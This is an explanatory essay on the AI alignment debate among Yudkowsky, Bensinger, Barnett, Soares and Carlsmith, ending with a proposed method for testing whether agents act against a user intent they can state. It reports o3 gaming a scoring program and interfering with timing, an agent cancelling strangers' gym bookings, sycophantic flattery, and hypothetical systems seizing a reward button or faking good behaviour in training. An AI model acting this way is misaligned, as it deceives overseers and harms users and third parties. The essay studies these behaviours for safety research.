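Eliezer Yudkowsky is a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. In "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" (2007), he imagined someone in a wheelchair whose mother is trapped in a burning building. This person has a device, the Outcome Pump, that brings about whatever outcome its owner specifies. It doesn't accept English, so the owner shows it a photograph of the mother and sets it to favour outcomes in which she is further from the centre of the building. The gas main then explodes and hurls her body into the air, away from the centre of the building.

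The owner could forbid explosions, but then she might fall from a window and break her neck. Each such rule prevents one bad outcome and leaves countless others possible. The owner wants her alive, unhurt and not traumatised, and would sacrifice the family dog, but not a stranger, to save her. He also has many more preferences that nobody would think to list. Yudkowsky concluded that no wish smaller than "an entire human morality" is safe.

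The Outcome Pump has no intelligence, so it can't understand or misunderstand a request. Some readers nonetheless took the story as a prediction that an intelligent machine would misunderstand one. In a 2024 restatement, Yudkowsky wrote that he had always expected a superintelligence to easily predict people's answers about the burning building. His point was that a great deal of information has to get into whatever steers a powerful system. For the sake of argument, he put the amount at 13,333 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. That many answers single out one possibility from 2^13,333, a number with about 4,000 digits, so a system won't end up with the right preferences by luck. The essay doesn't claim that putting the information there is hard, and its argument is compatible with people typing in the answers by hand.

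### The genie that knows

Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, wrote "The genie knows, but doesn't care" (2013) in reply to Richard Loosemore, who had argued that an AI too confused to tell human pleasure from a dopamine drip would also be too confused to be dangerous. Bensinger agreed that a superintelligence would know what people meant, probably better than they did themselves, but he worried that it would gain this understanding only after its goals were set.

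In his account, programmers start with a modest system that rewrites itself until it becomes a superintelligence. They have to give it goals before either they or the system understand human values well, and each rewrite serves the goals it already has. By the time it fully understands what its programmers intended, it has no reason to act on that unless they had already given it the goal of doing what they intended. They could tell the early system to become friendly once it was clever enough, but they would have to define "friendly", and any mistake in the definition would affect every later rewrite.

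Bensinger's genie pursues exactly the goals in its code and doesn't care whether they match what the programmers had in mind.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, give a starker version in *Why are you imagining a smart AI doing such stupid, trivial things?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They describe an AI that wants only to make as many tiny titanium cubes as possible. It understands happiness completely, and ignoring happiness is not an error on its part, because happiness isn't part of its goal. They compare it to a skilled driver who doesn't want to go anywhere you care about.

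The cube example shows that a highly intelligent system can have strange goals, but not how often developers would build one. Bensinger gives a reason to expect such systems, but he was writing about goals that programmers specify in code before the system knows much. Developers of language models first pre-train them on human writing and do most of the shaping of their behaviour afterwards.

### What Barnett thought GPT-4 had changed

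In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that people at MIRI should now consider alignment easier than they used to. He was disputing the claim that it would be hard to specify human values in a form a machine could use. He said repeatedly that he was not accusing them of having predicted machines that couldn't understand those values.

An AI might understand what people value but keep quiet or lie about it. Specifying values requires something like a function *V* that takes a description of an outcome and returns how good it is, and that people can consult and check. Barnett thought GPT-4 was close to being such a function, with judgment about as good as an ordinary person's. If someone asks it whether blowing up the building is a good way to rescue the mother, it answers no and can explain why. It also generally does what people mean when they give it instructions.

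Barnett found support for his reading in MIRI's own work. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares first pointed out that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. He then treated working out the right objective and getting the machine to pursue it as two separate tasks, both necessary. Barnett claimed that language models had made the first task much easier, but he said plainly that they hadn't solved the second.

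His argument can be put in terms of Yudkowsky's bits. If a model that anyone can query already contains the information about human values, developers may need to give a new system only a short instruction to maximise whatever that model rates highly, instead of putting 13,333 bits into the new system's preferences.

Bensinger replied that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is also a short instruction, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. The comparison is a little unfair to Barnett, because a stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the situation, while a language model can be part of the system making the decision and use everything that system knows. But Bensinger was right that being able to describe a goal briefly doesn't mean we know how to make a system adopt it.

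### Why the replies didn't settle it

Yudkowsky answered that GPT-4's good answers reflect what the system believes, and that he had always considered getting beliefs right the easy part. Predicting what people will approve of is a matter of fact, but making a system want it is a different kind of problem, and he compared the difference to Hume's distinction between "is" and "ought". Elsewhere in the exchange, he likened progress on prediction to making better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would need good bearings but was never held back by the lack of them.

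He also objected to connecting a value function to an AI. The function has to exist physically somewhere. If it is a person pressing a button, a capable system may satisfy its goal as well by drugging the person or seizing the button as by behaving well. Barnett was more hopeful that supervisors could stay in control, because he thinks judging work is usually easier than producing it and developers can use other tools to help them judge. His argument is more convincing for a plumbing diagram than for the airline cancellations that Kongsilp's simulated customers couldn't check.

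Bensinger argued that wants should be harder to instil than beliefs. A flaw in reasoning that spoils a system's predictions about people will usually spoil its predictions about chemistry too, so any training that rewards accuracy works against it. Such training doesn't correct wrong goals in the same way, because a system can have them and still be excellent at chemistry. Critics pointed out that developers decide what to reward, and can penalise bad conduct as directly as bad predictions. But developers can penalise only conduct, and a system that wanted to calculate digits of pi, and believed that pleasing its developers was the best way to get the chance, would behave in training just like one that wanted to please them. The developers then have the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann described, except that they are inferring the wants of a machine. They can at least look inside the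 machine, though they understand only part of what they find.

Soares replied that the hard part of specifying values had always been finding a goal that stays good when something very powerful pursues it, not working out what to do when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. People's approval of what a system does in everyday cases doesn't determine that goal. A system could test whether it should serve what people value or what they approve of by creating an outcome that looks wonderful to them but isn't, and watching them approve.

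When Barnett asked for a prediction, Soares imagined training a model only on text through 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He didn't expect it to invent the indirect proposals that researchers have since made, such as having the machine work out what people would want on reflection. The result would be some evidence about original thought on the subject, but he granted that the test measures the disputed ability only loosely.

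He also conceded that choosing the target wouldn't be all that hard if developers could point a system at people's values indirectly instead of writing them out. He thought most of the difficulty was in pointing a powerful system at anything at all.

### Two meanings of "human values"

Barnett and Yudkowsky disagree partly because they use the phrase "human values" differently. Barnett mostly means the judgements people give when someone asks them. Yudkowsky often means something closer to humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for much longer. GPT-4 can supply the judgements people make now, but working out what they would conclude after centuries of moral argument might require ideas that nobody has had yet, and no collection of human answers contains those.

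Barnett fairly responded that Yudkowsky himself advised developers to begin with systems that do limited tasks, which need to know far less than the whole of ethics. The 2007 essay is also about the judgements in one person's head, and ordinary judgement is enough to reject an exploding building. So the essay's example favours Barnett's meaning, even if Yudkowsky's larger project needed the other one.

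Which meaning of "what people want" matters depends on what the system can do. An assistant ordering a tap cartridge for the woman in Leeds needs to know what she would say if asked, and perhaps what she would say the next morning. A system that could remake the world to match her answers would also need to know which answers she would take back.

### Carlsmith's argument from early concepts

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts that a system can know what people want without caring about it, but thinks that knowing early makes caring more likely. He contrasts AI training with natural selection, a comparison Yudkowsky and Soares often use. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet people use contraception. Evolution could not have given them the goal of spreading their genes as such, because until recently no human had the concept. A language model acquires concepts like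 honesty and helpfulness from human text near the start of its development. When developers later reward honest answers, the model already has a concept of honesty that its motives can form around.

Carlsmith also cites as evidence how easily fairly simple training has produced good behaviour, including in situations somewhat unlike those in training. He complains that people who treat every strange outburst from a chatbot as a sign that alignment is hard should also learn from the many times nothing strange happens. When he wrote this, he was about to join Anthropic, which develops language models, but he was speaking for himself.

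Having the right concept available may not be enough, because the wrong ones become available too. Suppose training favours goals that are simple to express in the model's existing concepts, and each extra bit of description halves a goal's chances. If "help the user" takes 40 bits and "get high ratings" takes 35, the ratings goal is 2⁵, or 32, times as likely. A model with richer concepts might need only 20 and 15 bits, but the ratio would still be 32. Carlsmith's argument works well against goals that people would find bizarre, but less well against wanting approval, which is a human motive. ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 suggests that this is the kind of rival goal to worry about.

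Carlsmith's own confidence is limited. He thinks it quite plausible that current models' motives would turn out to be strange if anyone could see them properly, and that later models' motives will be strange too. He also warns that researchers who report finding human-like concepts inside models may be finding only the ones they know how to recognise.

Carlsmith's second argument doesn't depend on AIs having human motives. Image classifiers sometimes make mistakes no person would make, yet many are reliable enough to use. Similarly, an AI with odd motives could be safe if it follows instructions and reliably refuses chances to deceive people or take control from them. It would need perfect values only if people meant to let it run the future without correction, which Carlsmith doesn't want. He still calls it extremely dangerous to rely on AIs smarter than people to refuse such chances.

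### Where the two sides part

Set out in order, the pessimistic argument has five steps, and less of the disagreement is about understanding than the exchange might suggest.

| Step | Where people leave the argument |
|---|---|
| A very capable system will be able to predict what people want. | Nobody in this debate disputes it. |
| Developers will struggle to get a usable statement of what people want. | Barnett leaves here. Soares thinks ordinary answers are too weak a guide for a powerful system, but that an indirect description might work. |
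| A system can know what people want and pursue something else. | Nobody disputes that it is possible. |
| Current training won't reliably give a system the goals its developers intend. | Carlsmith has doubts, because human concepts come early. Barnett has doubts, because he expects supervision to hold up. |
| A powerful system with slightly wrong goals would take control and leave little that people value. | Carlsmith accepts this for systems that pursue long-term outcomes as hard as they can. He denies that developers have to build those. |

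Progress in reading intent bears mainly on the second step. It bears on the fourth only if, as Carlsmith suggests, understanding helps training work. An assistant that understands the woman in Leeds twice as well therefore strengthens Barnett's part of the argument but leaves most of Yudkowsky's unaffected.

### When models act against an intent they can state

In reply to Yudkowsky's restatement, Barnett insisted that language models not only understand instructions but usually carry them out as intended. He asked whether certain observations would count against the pessimists' theory, including a model that matched a top human professional at long computer-based projects and pursued goals coherently for months, while generally doing what people meant and letting them shut it down or modify it. This is a useful test because current assistants' good behaviour on short tasks doesn't show whether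 such a model would behave as well. But passing it wouldn't satisfy someone who expects trouble only once a system could win a conflict with its developers.

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, described several counterexamples in "Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking" (2025). In one task, OpenAI's model o3 had to make a program run faster. Instead, it wrote code that found and returned the correct answer the scoring program had already worked out, and interfered with the timing. When METR asked o3 ten times whether cheating of this kind fitted the user's intentions, it answered no every time.

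That is good evidence that o3 could identify what the user wanted, but weaker evidence about what happened while it wrote the code, because a question about the user's intentions hints at the right answer. A developer who responded by explaining the task more clearly would probably be fixing the wrong problem. METR found cheating in about 30% of runs on one set of research tasks and under 1% of runs on a larger, more general set. In many of the research tasks, models could see how their work would be scored, which may explain much of the difference.

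Carlsmith observes that the known cases of AI misconduct mostly serve goals a person can recognise, such as finishing the task. The o3 case fits that description. This is somewhat reassuring to anyone worried that AI systems will pursue alien goals, such as making titanium cubes, but the user in the o3 case still didn't get the faster program they wanted.

### Counting the four combinations

Anyone with access to a model can measure how often it acts against a user's intent that it can state. One example is the agent that got its user into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations. A tester could recreate this case by building a copy of a booking system that lets the agent cancel strangers' bookings, then asking it for a place in a full class. Before the run, the person giving the task would write down what she wants and what she would mind.

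The tester then gives the request to a fresh copy of the same model and asks what the user would want and what she would object to. The questions should be open, because one like "Would she mind if you cancelled someone's booking?" gives the answer away. This copy must be separate from the agent that does the task because the question can act as a reminder, and Guo and colleagues found that a reminder alone made some models use preferences they had been ignoring. Finally, the tester lets the agent do the task and records what it did from the system's logs instead of the agent's own account.

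Suppose this produces the following counts over 200 tasks.

| | Acts as the user wants | Acts against what she wants |
|---|---|---|
| States her intent correctly | 150 | 18 |
| States it wrongly | 12 | 20 |

The agent acted wrongly in 38 of 200 tasks. It did so in 18 of the 168 tasks (about 11%) where it correctly stated what the user wanted, and in 20 of the 32 (about 63%) where its statement was wrong. The agent clearly does better when it understands the request, but if it understood every request and still went wrong 11% of the time, there would be about 21 bad outcomes instead of 38. Preventing those 21 would require changing what its training rewards or blocking it from cancelling other people's bookings altogether.

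In 12 tasks, the system misread the user but did the right thing anyway. This may have been luck, or the result of a safe habit such as never touching another person's account. Such a habit is worth keeping because it works even when the system misunderstands the user.

Now suppose a newer model states the intent correctly in 190 tasks but acts against it in 30 of them, and goes wrong in 6 of the other 10. A developer would see a slight improvement by looking only at the total of 36 bad outcomes, or a large one by testing only understanding. But the four counts show that the rate of acting against a known intent has risen from 11% to 16%. With numbers this small, the rise could be chance.

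The tester has to distinguish agents that disregard what the user wants from agents that try to do it and make a mistake. An agent that accidentally cancels a booking by pressing the wrong button while looking for a free place has not disregarded the user's wishes. In many of the failures in the test by Yang and colleagues, the agent had the right information but couldn't work the website. Such failures should be counted separately.

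The tasks must also include some temptation. If every class has free places, the agent never has to choose between getting the booking and respecting other people, so a perfect score doesn't show which it would choose. Running each task twice, once with a permitted way to succeed and once without, shows how much the temptation changes the agent's behavior.

Even if none of 200 tasks produces a knowing violation, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5%, or three bad bookings in every 200. A model might also behave better in the copied booking system than in a real gym if it recognises the copy as a test. Testers should therefore also check the logs of real bookings, where strangers who have lost their places are likely to complain.
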